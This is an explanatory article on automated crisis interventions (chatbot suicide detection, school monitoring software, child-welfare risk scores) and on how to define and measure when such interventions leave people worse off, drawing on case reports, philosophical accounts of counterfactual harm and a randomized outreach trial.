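# When well-meant automated interventions in a crisis make things worse

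## What automated crisis interventions are and how they work

An automated crisis intervention is an action that software triggers when information about a person, such as a message, a search or an official record, suggests a risk of suicide, violence or child abuse. The action can range from a helpline number on a screen to a police visit, a stay in a psychiatric ward or an investigation of a family. Companies, schools and public agencies run these systems to protect people, but an intervention can leave the person it was meant to protect worse off than if the system had done nothing.

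These systems can reach many people. More than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (Paige, Boudreaux and Ayer, 2024) reports that software monitors millions of American students and that many parents do not know it exists.

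### Four settings

Chatbots are the newest setting for these interventions. When someone tells ChatGPT, Claude or a companion app that they want to die or hurt somebody, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flags the message. The usual response to a suicidal message is a helpline number, and nearly a dozen US states now require companion chatbots to have some such procedure, according to Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said that human reviewers look at conversations in which users threaten others and may refer an imminent threat to the police, but that it was not then referring self-harm cases. OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) pointed out that the figure came with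 no baseline for comparison.

Other software monitors accounts in the background. Products such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert scan what students write on school accounts and devices, and alert school staff and sometimes the police. An alert can lead to a welfare check, a visit, usually by police, to see whether someone is safe. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer et al., 2025) reviewed the websites of 14 such companies and found two that contact the police after school hours. Social media companies run similar software. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes a Florida girl who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the comment, the company alerted the FBI, and she was arrested at her school within hours.

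In child protection the first signal normally comes from a human being, such as a teacher or a neighbor who calls an agency. The automated part is a risk score that helps staff decide whether to look into the call. The best-known example covers the county around Pittsburgh, which has used its model since August 2016; Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* calls it the first of its kind in child welfare. The wider American system works like a funnel. Agencies received 4.365 million referrals in the 2024 fiscal year and screened in 47.1% of them, by the figures in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024 did abuse and neglect really decline* (2026). At the narrow end, CWLA's *The Nation’s Children* (2026) gives 532,228 child victims. (One referral can concern several children, so dividing one number by the other gives nothing useful, and a case that investigators could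 not confirm may still have been real.)

Online platforms also use software to look for child sexual abuse material. The software matches files against digital fingerprints of known images or classifies images that haven't been catalogued yet. US law requires platforms to report what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes the reports on to the police. AI companies now build such software too. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes a detection tool released in November 2026.

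When the danger is suicide, the same person may be helped or harmed by the intervention. In other crises, it can help one person and harm another. A report of abuse material may rescue a child, or it may ruin a parent who photographed their child's rash for a doctor. An investigation may protect a child, or it may end in taking the child from a home that was safe enough. So when asking whether an intervention left people worse off, it matters which people are meant.

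### From trigger to aftermath

In most of these systems, software detects a possible sign of crisis and turns it into a score. If the score passes a threshold, it triggers an intervention. A person may review the case before it goes to someone who can respond. Passing the case to anyone outside the conversation, such as a reviewer, a parent or the police, is an escalation. Showing the user a helpline number is not an escalation, because nobody else learns of the case.

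OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults that includes nearly the whole sequence. A user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short notice that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, with a request to check in but no transcript.

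Any step in such a chain can fail, starting with detection. Hanson describes a test in which researchers told a chatbot they had been wondering about death lately, "but not how or when it would happen". The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Software can just as easily flag harmless text. A student in Lawrence, Kansas, told Lurye that her school's software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

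Scores may also measure the wrong thing. The Allegheny model gives each referral a score from 1 to 20 that predicts whether the child will be removed from home, which is a decision by the authorities and only a stand-in for abuse. For suicide, a score can quickly go out of date. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) note that people can move toward crisis and back within a single conversation. A person labelled "low-risk" may soon act on thoughts they never voiced, while someone labelled "high-risk" may have calmed down by the time institutions intervene, and be harmed by the intervention.

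Lowering the threshold means the system misses fewer people in danger but flags more people who were never in danger. Where to set it depends on what the system does after flagging someone. Anthropic writes that Claude's detection also covers users who want to help a distressed friend, and fiction with heavy themes of suicide. Such broad detection is reasonable if it leads to a list of helplines, but would be terrible if it led to a police visit.

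Human review ought to catch the worst mistakes, where it exists. O'Daffer and colleagues found that 6 of their 14 companies reported having it, but this is hard to verify from outside. They list Gaggle among the companies without a review team, yet according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, Gaggle says that trained safety professionals check flagged material before schools see it. Reviewers do sometimes overrule the software. In Allegheny County, a response is the default for the highest scores, and staff followed that default in 61% of cases between late 2016 and late 2018, according to the county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Staff were therefore not just rubber-stamping the default, but the figure doesn't show whether they were right to overrule it in the remaining cases.

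Review also takes time, and *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that handles this by asking the student first. When the software detects a risk, the chatbot asks whether it has understood correctly. If the student says yes and confirms a severe issue, the chatbot asks how serious it is, gives a helpline number and helps write a safety plan, while an automatic message goes to school staff. If the student says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours. This spares some students a needless alarm, but a suicidal student who says no out of fear may wait up to a day before a clinician reads the chat.

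Detecting distress often achieves little because the hand-off to help fails. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to help. Referrals can also be poor. Saltz and Leibowicz contrast giving someone only a phone number with what clinicians call a warm handoff, in which a provider connects the patient directly to further care. They also warn that cutting off a conversation in a moment of crisis may itself be harmful. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists another open problem, which is that some users do not want to talk to a human at all.

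The next stages, the response and the aftermath, are mostly outside the software's control. Lurye's main case is a 13-year-old in Tennessee who used a chat on her school account to make an offensive joke about killing Mexicans, after friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. Gaggle flagged the joke, and police arrested her before the morning was over. Her family said she was interrogated, strip-searched and kept in a cell overnight. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation. Two years later, her mother said, she was still terrified of meeting one of the officers who had arrested her.

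### False alarms, missed cases and accuracy

A false alarm is a trigger that fires for a person who is not in the danger the system looks for, or does not pose it. The Tennessee arrest followed a false alarm of the second kind, by her mother's account of the joke. A missed case is a person in danger for whom no trigger fired, or for whom one fired and no one acted. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported on failures of that sort.

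Standard measures of a detector include sensitivity, the share of people in danger for whom it triggers, and specificity, the share of people not in danger for whom it does not. A school counselor who receives an alert most wants to know how likely it is to be real, but neither measure is that probability. It is called the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true cases, and it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the monitored population that is in danger. Where danger is rare, even a detector with high sensitivity and specificity can produce mostly false alarms.

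In Lawrence, school officials judged almost two-thirds of more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts to be nonissues. If they judged correctly and every other alert reflected a real danger, the positive predictive value was a little over a third. These records can't be used to estimate sensitivity because they don't include students the software missed.

All of these numbers also depend on how "danger" is defined. Saltz and Leibowicz cite Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. The label "high risk" is therefore wrong more than nine times in ten as a prediction of death, though it may be right nearly every time as a sign that somebody is suffering and could use help. Such a sign is enough to justify a phone call, but forced hospitalization needs a much stronger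 justification.

An automated intervention can do harm in two ways, and accuracy measures cover only one of them. It can harm someone who was never in danger, like the girl in Tennessee, and a better detector would reduce that. It can also make things worse for someone who really was in danger. Lurye reports that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalization under state law. Sam Boyd, an attorney with the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a really high number of children remember such an examination as traumatic and damaging. Boyd is an advocate and was not offering a measurement. But if the examination does harm a child who was suicidal, the alert still counts as a success under every accuracy measure.

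Automated interventions can also harm people who never trigger them. Saltz and Leibowicz write that many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalization. This fear deters disclosure, so even a system that detects danger well can have fewer and fewer signs to detect.

### Which errors come to light

When a system misses someone who then dies, the death is a public event with a date, and the conversation often survives for the family to read. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A reader of such a conversation can point to the message at which somebody should have stepped in, though nobody can tell from a transcript whether stepping in would have saved her. The same kind of hindsight applies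 to violence. Months before the 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI had banned the attacker's account without telling the police.

Harm from automated interventions is hard to trace to the software because it is recorded in separate places, if it is recorded at all. A hospital's record of an admission or a police record of an arrest may not mention the software, and a person's decision never to confide in anyone again leaves no record. The Tennessee case is traceable largely because the parents sued. Even then, Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, responded that the school system had not used the product as intended. He may well be right, which is part of the difficulty, because when so many parties handle a case, each can shift responsibility to another.

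The AI Incident Database records some of this harm. Its *Lawrence Public Schools (USD 497)* page lists students' allegations that Gaggle flagged art photos as child pornography and casual messages as threats. A student can show that a photo was wrongly flagged by producing it, but someone who was suicidal and whom the response made worse has no comparable evidence, because the alert was correct.

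Companies and lawmakers, like the press, mostly focus on failures to protect people. In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards weaken over long conversations and that its classifiers had failed to block some harmful content. It did not list overreaction among these faults, though it conceded in 2026 that a notice to a trusted contact may not reflect exactly what the user is going through. Most of the state laws that Hanson describes require companies to report how many referrals they make, so a referral that frightened someone into silence counts the same as one that saved a life.

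The benefits of intervening are about as hard to see as the harms. A student who would have attempted suicide if a counselor had not called looks much the same in the records as one who would never have tried. Officials in Lawrence say that the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. They may be right, but the alerts alone cannot show how many of those threats would have led to harm. An Associated Press report carried by The Independent in March 2025 found no independent study in which school monitoring measurably lowered suicide or violence. It cited a 2023 review by the research institute RAND that found "scant evidence" of benefits or of risks.

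A death after a system fails to act is the only outcome that reliably makes the news, so anyone who runs such a system has a reason to set a low threshold for intervening. This doesn't show that thresholds are too low, but it does make headlines and complaints a bad guide for setting them.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Counting the people an intervention leaves worse off first requires a baseline to compare them with. The baseline is usually no intervention at all, and the counterfactual harm is how much worse off people are than they would have been without the intervention.

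Randomized trials measure that comparison most directly. Researchers randomly assign who gets an alert or an offer of help, then compare the groups. This gives the treatment effect, the average difference the intervention makes, which can hide people who did badly. Trials suit light interventions, since hardly anyone would choose at random which children to take from their parents.

For heavy interventions such as hospitalization, researchers look for natural experiments, in which something close to chance determines who receives the intervention. If it is mostly luck whether a patient sees a doctor who hospitalizes people readily or one who does so reluctantly, comparing the two doctors' patients shows what hospitalization does. This method measures the effect only for patients whom some doctors would hospitalize and others would not, so the results may not apply to patients whom every doctor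 would have admitted.

Operating records from schools and platforms show how many alerts went out, how many looked real to the people who checked them, and sometimes what happened next. They cannot show what difference the interventions made, because they rarely include anyone for whom the system did not act. Researchers also send chatbots scripted messages to test whether they do too little or too much in a given situation, but these tests do not cover what happens after the chatbot replies. Interviews and case reports describe what a police visit is like and why someone stops talking afterwards. They are the best source on how harm happens, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens, since the people who agree to talk may not be typical.

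## What it means for an intervention to have made someone worse off

According to *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), the most widely accepted definition of harm also compares how people fare with how they would have fared otherwise. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account. It is "counterfactual" because one side of the comparison never happened.

Suppose that software flags a student's message, the police take her to a psychiatric ward, and a month after coming home she attempts suicide. The alert harmed her if she would not otherwise have made the attempt. But she might have made it anyway, or sooner. She can't both go to the ward and stay at home, so nobody can observe both outcomes. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, point out that the effect on an individual remains unobservable after the outcome,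 and that even extensive data on other people can't fully settle it.

If Gaggle had not flagged the Tennessee girl's joke, she would almost certainly have slept at home that night, so counting her night in a cell as a harm requires no statistics. Harm is harder to establish when the outcome also occurs without intervention, as suicide attempts do.

### Saved, harmed, safe or lost

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as a suicide attempt within a year, everyone a system might flag belongs to one of four groups.

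| Group | With the intervention | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved | No attempt | Attempt |
| Harmed | Attempt | No attempt |
| Safe either way | No attempt | No attempt |
| Lost either way | Attempt | Attempt |

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, sort patients this way, with death as the bad outcome. The four groups don't correspond to true cases and false alarms. A student whom the software rightly flagged may belong to any of them, because being in danger means only that an attempt is more likely.

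A randomized trial measures two rates: p1, the share of people with the bad outcome when there is an intervention, and p0, the share when there is none. The people who make an attempt despite (or because of) the intervention are the harmed and the lost, so p1 = harmed + lost. Likewise p0 = saved + lost. Subtracting one from the other gives

p1 − p0 = harmed − saved.

The average effect is therefore only the difference between two groups, and the trial does not give the size of either. It does set limits. The harmed share can't be smaller than p1 − p0, or smaller than zero. It can't exceed p1, since all the harmed have the bad outcome with the intervention, and it can't exceed 1 − p0, since all of them would have been fine without it:

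max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ harmed share ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0).

If 10% of people in a trial attempt suicide with the intervention and 10% without it, the average effect is zero. The intervention may have changed nobody's outcome, so that the same 10% would have attempted suicide either way. Or it may have led 10% of people to an attempt they would not otherwise have made and prevented attempts by a different 10%. Any mixture in between fits the data equally well, and a larger trial would not help to tell them apart, because the uncertainty does not come from sampling error.

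Knowing more about the people in the trial can narrow the range. Suppose half of them live alone, and the intervention cuts attempts from 15% to 5% in that half but raises them from 5% to 15% in the other. The overall rates are still 10% and 10%. But at least 10% of those who live with others must be in the harmed group, which is 5% of everyone, so the possible share harmed across the whole trial narrows from 0–10% to 5–10%.

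The range narrows to a single value only when one of the two outcomes is certain, which Dawid and Senn call "a most unusual state of affairs". The night in the cell was such a case, because it would almost certainly not have happened without the alert. The range is also narrower when the outcome is rare. If one person in a thousand dies after an intervention, at most one in a thousand can have died because of it, though it may still have caused every death in the group.

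### Building harm into a system's objective

Richens and colleagues showed how a machine could calculate harm under the comparative account. Their method needs a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable's value from its causes and a random term for unrecorded factors. To work out what would have happened to a particular person under a different action, one keeps that person's random terms, changes the action and runs the equations again.

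Calculating harm requires a default action for comparison and a utility U, a number for how well off the person is. Once an action has led to an outcome, the model gives the utility the person would have had under the default. The harm h is the shortfall, max(0, U under the default − U in fact), averaged over whatever the model leaves uncertain. If the person did better than under the default, the harm is zero and the difference counts as benefit. Before anyone takes an action, its expected harm can be calculated by averaging over its possible outcomes. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the action's average effect on utility, so a system that maximizes average utility will accept any amount of extra harm in return for the same amount of extra benefit. A harm-averse system instead maximizes U − λh, where λ sets the extra weight on harm. With λ = 1, it accepts one unit of harm only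 in return for at least two units of benefit.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but 10% of patients given treatment 2 die when they would have lived without treatment, while treatment 1 causes no such deaths. Doctors would rather give treatment 1, and so would any system with λ above zero.

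The 10% comes from the details of the story, and researchers could not have learned it from a trial. In a trial, 20% of patients would die with either treatment and 50% without treatment. Given those rates, the share of patients harmed could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. To get 10%, Richens and colleagues had to assume that the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered without treatment.

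Richens and colleagues prove that a designer cannot reliably get the same caution by simply penalizing the system extra for every death after treatment 2. Their result covers any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome. If the outcome matters enough to the person, there is some change in how the world responds to the actions after which the system will choose a needlessly harmful one, meaning that another action would do at least as well on average with less harm. Suppose the patients change, so that treatment 1 is now the one that causes the fatal allergy. The penalty then pushes the system toward the harmful treatment. Retraining doesn't correct this, because both treatments still have a recovery rate of 80%.

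The proof is sound, but it shows only that such a change exists, not that one is likely. The harm-averse objective avoids the problem only if the system has the right causal model. If an ordinary system can't tell from its data that the two treatments have traded places, a harm-averse system with the same data can't either.

Another example shows more clearly what the counterfactual adds. Alice invests $80 and can expect $100 back, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up by as much as 20 times or down to nothing, make a trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel and return the $80. An assistant that penalizes variability never picks the free $10, however risk-averse it is, and cancels the investment if it is cautious enough, because it penalizes the market's swings as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant never leaves Alice with less on average than if it had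 left the investment alone. It takes the $10 once λ, its degree of harm aversion, passes about 12, but below that it multiplies her bet by 20, so a harm-averse assistant isn't always prudent. A crisis system that penalized every bad outcome equally, whoever caused it, would have a similar reason to interfere with people who were better left alone.

Richens and colleagues used randomized trial data to model how the dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, affects symptom relief. The default was no drug. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day with no penalty for harm, and 17.3 mg with a penalty weight of λ = 100. A dose low enough to reduce the average benefit by 0.2% halved the expected harm, and one that reduced the benefit by 2% removed 90% of the harm. Near the best dose, extra milligrams add almost no average benefit but make patients' responses more variable, so more patients end up worse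 off than with no drug.

These harm figures also depend on the model's assumption that a patient who responds better than 70% of patients at one dose would do so at every dose, including zero. The trials could not test this. If patients' ranks change with dose, the harm could be quite different even with the same trial data.

### Did the act cause the harm?

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) bases its definition of harm on causation. On this account, an act harms someone if it leaves them below a default level of well-being and if choosing it over some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. The test for causation considers what would have happened under a different act, and it can hold other facts as they actually were.

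The difference matters in cases of what philosophers call pre-emption, where one cause produces an effect before another can. In an example that Beckers and colleagues take from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so on the simple comparison the heart attack did him no harm, which seems absurd. Suppose that a chatbot's false alarm sends the police to a man's door at nine o'clock, and that a worried neighbor would otherwise have called them at ten. The man is hardly worse off than he would have been without the alarm, since the police would have come either way. Beckers and colleagues can hold fixed the fact that the neighbor never called. The police would then not have come without the alarm, so the alarm harmed him.

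Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by counting only the alarm's direct effect and leaving out its effect through the neighbor. Beckers and colleagues object that whoever picks which effects to count can tailor the answer. Richens and colleagues reply that direct harm and total harm are different quantities, and that people sometimes mean one and sometimes the other. That seems right. Deciding whom to blame for the visit requires knowing the direct harm, but deciding whether to switch off the chatbot's alarm requires knowing the total harm, because switching it off would not have spared the man.

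Holding facts fixed can also make a definition count too much as harm. Richens and colleagues imagine an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. Had the officer tried, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. The officer couldn't have changed the outcome, yet under the rival definition he harmed the soldier, because that definition allows us to hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter never fired.

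The other standard difficulty is that failing to help can count as harm. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so under the bare comparative account Batman has harmed him, which is implausible. Richens and colleagues solve this problem with a default action, here giving nothing, and Beckers and colleagues solve it with a default level of well-being, here what Robin could expect. Neither group gives a general rule for choosing the default. Beckers and colleagues note that withholding a tip plausibly harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but not one in a European country where nobody expects them.

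Richens and colleagues contrast a doctor who leaves a patient untreated, against the guidelines, with a passing bystander who does the same. If the patient dies, the doctor has done harm, while the bystander has failed to help. It isn't obvious which of them a chatbot resembles when a user says they want to die and it alerts nobody. In the US states that require companion chatbots to have a procedure for such users, failing to show a helpline now looks more like the doctor's omission, though few people would yet say the same of not calling the police. Bradley thought disputes like these hopeless and called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" that better-behaved notions should replace. Here, most of the difficulty can be avoided by stating each time what the intervention is being compared with.

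### Worse off than under what?

A chatbot that could send the police to a suicidal user could instead do nothing, show a helpline number or keep talking. Suppose, using an invented figure, that 8% of such users attempt suicide after a police visit.

| Alternative to the visit | Attempts under the alternative | Effect of the visit on attempts | Share the visit harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 10% | 2 points lower | 0–8% |
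| Helpline message | 9% | 1 point lower | 0–8% |
| Further conversation | 7% | 1 point higher | 1–8% |

On average, the same visits lead to fewer attempts than silence would, but more than further conversation would. A company could therefore truthfully report that its police referrals do better than nothing, even though a gentler response would have done better.

Making the usual protocol the default is riskier. Beckers and colleagues point out that on the definition of Richens and colleagues, the default action can never do harm, because it is compared with itself. A doctor who follows the guidelines and triggers a rare, severe allergic reaction would then have harmed nobody. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline for comparison, not necessarily harmless or right, and that someone asking whether the drug itself did harm should compare it with no drug. The reply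 works, but it lets whoever does the calculation choose the baseline, so an agency that always sends officers could take that as its baseline and conclude that its welfare checks harm no one.

People can also disagree about which alternatives existed. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. The manufacturer had given the car two options, the fence or a worse crash, and says the car chose the less harmful one. Bob says it should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle. The definition can't settle their argument, which is about whether the model should include two actions or three. People who have been forcibly hospitalized may similarly say that hospitalization and doing nothing were never the only options.

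### The case for sticking to averages

Many statisticians think decisions should not depend on individual counterfactuals at all. Dawid and Senn call using them this way "dangerously misguided". They would instead estimate how similar people do on average under each option and pick the option with the better average. No other rule that uses the same information leads to more good outcomes, so whenever concern for counterfactual harm changes the decision, more people do badly.

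They illustrate this with a treatment invented by the computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who defend counterfactual reasoning. Among men, 49% recover with the treatment and 21% without it. Further data on what men choose for themselves imply that the treatment saves 49% and harms 21%. If a doctor applies the maxim "first, do no harm" by counting each harmed patient three times, the harm outweighs the benefit (63 against 49), and the doctor withholds the treatment. As a result, 21% of the men recover instead of 49%.

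Sarvet and Stensrud, who say they favor neither approach, also worry about accountability. Nobody ever learns which of the four groups a person belonged to, so nobody can check afterwards whether a harm-averse policy achieved its aim. And they doubt whether the groups are real, because there may be no fact about what this student would have done at home, only a probability.

*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) returns to the invented treatment and shows that averages also reveal the harm if the men are grouped by whether they would have chosen the treatment. The harm falls entirely on those who would not have chosen it, all of whom die if treated. Every man who would have chosen it dies without it. The paper then proves that, given the same trial data and the same data on people's own choices, a counterfactual analysis can establish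 that some harm occurred in exactly the cases where an analysis of averages can. This weakens the case for using counterfactuals to detect harm, though it doesn't narrow the range in the 10% example, where neither method can establish or rule out harm.

If the men in the example choose for themselves, 70% recover, which is more than if everybody or nobody is treated. Real people are far less reliable judges of what will help them, and a suicidal crisis is the standard reason for overriding their judgment. Still, someone's refusal of a police visit or a hospital bed may be evidence of how it would affect them, and forced interventions ignore that evidence.

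The newest defense of counterfactuals, *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026), responds to critics who say that weighing harm more heavily than benefit leads to nonsense. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil had given the example of Russian roulette with a choice between a one-in-six and a one-in-seven chance of death. If a life saved by choosing the safer gun counts half as much as one saved by choosing the other, the more dangerous gun scores higher. Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a bail hearing. If a judge releases people, one in six will be rearrested. Cash bail, which may mean jail, lowers this to one in seven. If each person's outcome under bail is independent of their outcome under release, bail prevents rearrest for 14% of people and causes it for 12%. A judge who cares more about the harm of coercion than about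 its preventive benefit could reasonably release them. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if one ranks whole sets of possible outcomes. They concede that the preferences can look inconsistent to someone who ranks only the outcomes that actually occur.

This answers the charge of incoherence but does not solve the problem of testing. The 12% comes from assuming independence. The two rearrest rates alone are consistent with a harmed share anywhere from 0% to 14%. With this weighting, the judge should impose bail if the share is below about 2.4% and release people if it is above that, so the data cannot settle which decision is right.

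Part of the disagreement is avoidable. Koch and colleagues describe a class of objectives, called additive, whose average value depends only on the outcome rates under each option, so ordinary trials can estimate it. One simple additive objective includes a fixed penalty for the intervention itself. Much of the unease about police visits and locked wards concerns what they do to everyone who undergoes them, and a fixed penalty can account for that without requiring us to know who was saved and who was harmed. How large the penalty should be, and where that puts the threshold for acting, are questions for later.

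### What behavior does not reveal

If a system does estimate harm, an outsider might try to infer its estimates from its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how far this kind of inference can go. It assumes an AI system that acts as if it had an internal causal model, chooses the best action according to that model and correctly predicts the results of its actions in its usual setting. The observer sees the circumstances, the actions and the results.

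Even then, different internal models can fit the same record. In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients, some of whom have high blood pressure. Two models fit everything the observer has seen. But if the AI moves to patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed, one model predicts success rates of 80% for the new treatment and 20% for the old one, while the other predicts 40% and 80%, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

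The system's expected harm is also hard to determine. Bellot and colleagues show that behavior only narrows it to a range. Their measure of fairness, which is whether a person would have fared the same as a member of another group, is even harder to determine, because behavior can never show that a system is even close to fair by its own model. For harm, the reason is the same as with the four groups. An observer's model and the system's can have the same p1 and p0 but imply different numbers of people harmed. If the attempt rate is 10% with and without a police visit, an auditor with complete records could not tell whether a chatbot's internal model implies that the visits harm nobody or one user in ten.

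## Randomized trials of automated alerts and outreach

Even complete records of a system's interventions give only p1, the rate of bad outcomes with the intervention, and not p0, the rate without it. The people the system left alone can't supply p0, because it left them alone for a reason. If chance decides who receives the intervention instead, two large groups start out nearly alike, even in ways nobody measured, so the untreated group shows roughly what would have happened, on average, to the treated group without the intervention.

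### Unrequested help for suicidal patients

The trial most relevant to chatbots and school monitoring is Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022), *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*. Patients at four American health systems fill in a nine-question form at routine visits, which includes a question about how often in the past two weeks they have had thoughts of death or of hurting themselves. Software searched the records for adults who had answered "more than half the days" or "nearly every day" and immediately assigned each at random to one of three groups. It assigned 18,882 people between March 2015 and September 2018, none of whom had asked for the extra help the trial offered.

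The researchers did not contact the usual-care group. Usual care included risk assessments, and safety plans for patients at high risk, according to National Elf Service, a website that summarizes mental health research. Everyone else was due to receive a message through the online patient portal. The message expressed concern, described a program, and explained that the program was part of a study and that patients could decline. People who didn't answer received reminders and up to two more rounds of invitations.

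One program was care management. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016), the trial's protocol, describes how patients regularly filled in a suicide-risk questionnaire online. Care managers passed the scores to the patients' own clinicians and recommended how soon to see each patient, within two business days for someone with a specific current suicide plan. The other was a website that taught four skills from dialectical behavior therapy, a structured treatment that reduces repeated self-harm among volunteers. The skills were two forms of mindfulness, paced breathing and acting against the urges that come with painful emotions. Coaches sent encouragement and reminders. Both programs lasted up to a year and supplemented usual care.

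A Zelen design, named after the statistician who proposed it in 1979, randomizes people first and then asks for consent only from those who are offered something. Simon, Shortreed and DeBar (2021), in *Zelen design clinical trials*, explain why it suits outreach. An unrequested message may support some people and offend others, who then use less treatment than they otherwise would have. A conventional trial would enroll only people who had agreed to join a study of outreach, so it would miss many of those likely to be offended. The Zelen design measures the effect of making the offer to everyone, including those who ignore it, which is also what a platform that sends crisis messages to its users needs to know.

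About 44% of the patients offered a program never replied. The table combines the published results with participation figures from a talk by two of the investigators (Simon and Shortreed, 2021, *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*). A hazard ratio compares how fast first events accumulate in two groups, so 1.29 means a rate 29% higher than under usual care. The ranges are 97.5% confidence intervals.

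| | Usual care | Care management | Skills training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 6,187 | 6,230 | 6,227 |
| Ever took part | – | 31% | 39% |
| Took part beyond nine months | – | 17% | 2% |
| Self-harm within 18 months | 162 (3.10%) | 172 (3.27%) | 206 (3.92%) |
| Hazard ratio, any self-harm | – | 1.07 (0.84–1.37) | 1.29 (1.02–1.64) |
| Hazard ratio, severe self-harm | – | 1.03 (0.71–1.51) | 1.34 (0.94–1.91) |
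| Hazard ratio, broader definition | – | 1.10 (0.92–1.33) | 1.17 (0.97–1.41) |

(The percentages allow for people who left the health systems early. The published abstract prints 3.27% for usual care too, apparently by mistake; Psychiatric News Alert's *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022) gives 3.10%.)

Neither program reduced self-harm, and skills training seems to have increased it. The self-harm rate was 3.92% among people offered skills training and 3.10% among those offered neither program. Taken at face value, these rates mean that the offer led at least 0.8% of the people who got it (about one in 120), and at most 3.9%, to harm themselves. The rates for care management are consistent with no effect, but also with a program that led 3% of patients to harm themselves and prevented nearly as many others from doing so.

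There are good reasons to be cautious about the result for skills training. The interval starts at 1.02, which is almost no effect. The increase in severe self-harm, meaning self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, was not statistically significant. That estimate was no smaller, at 1.34, but it was much less certain because there were fewer events, so it neither confirms nor undermines the main result.

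The offer may also have changed what was recorded. A patient in touch with a coach might be readier to seek care after an injury, or to admit that it was deliberate. Simon and Shortreed describe two checks planned in advance. One counts only severe cases, which should reduce any difference in seeking care, because people with serious injuries have less choice about going to hospital. The other also counts injuries and poisonings not confirmed as self-harm, which should remove any difference in candor. With that broader definition, the hazard ratio fell to 1.17. Part of the gap may have been due to a difference in candor, or adding accidents to the count may have diluted a real effect.

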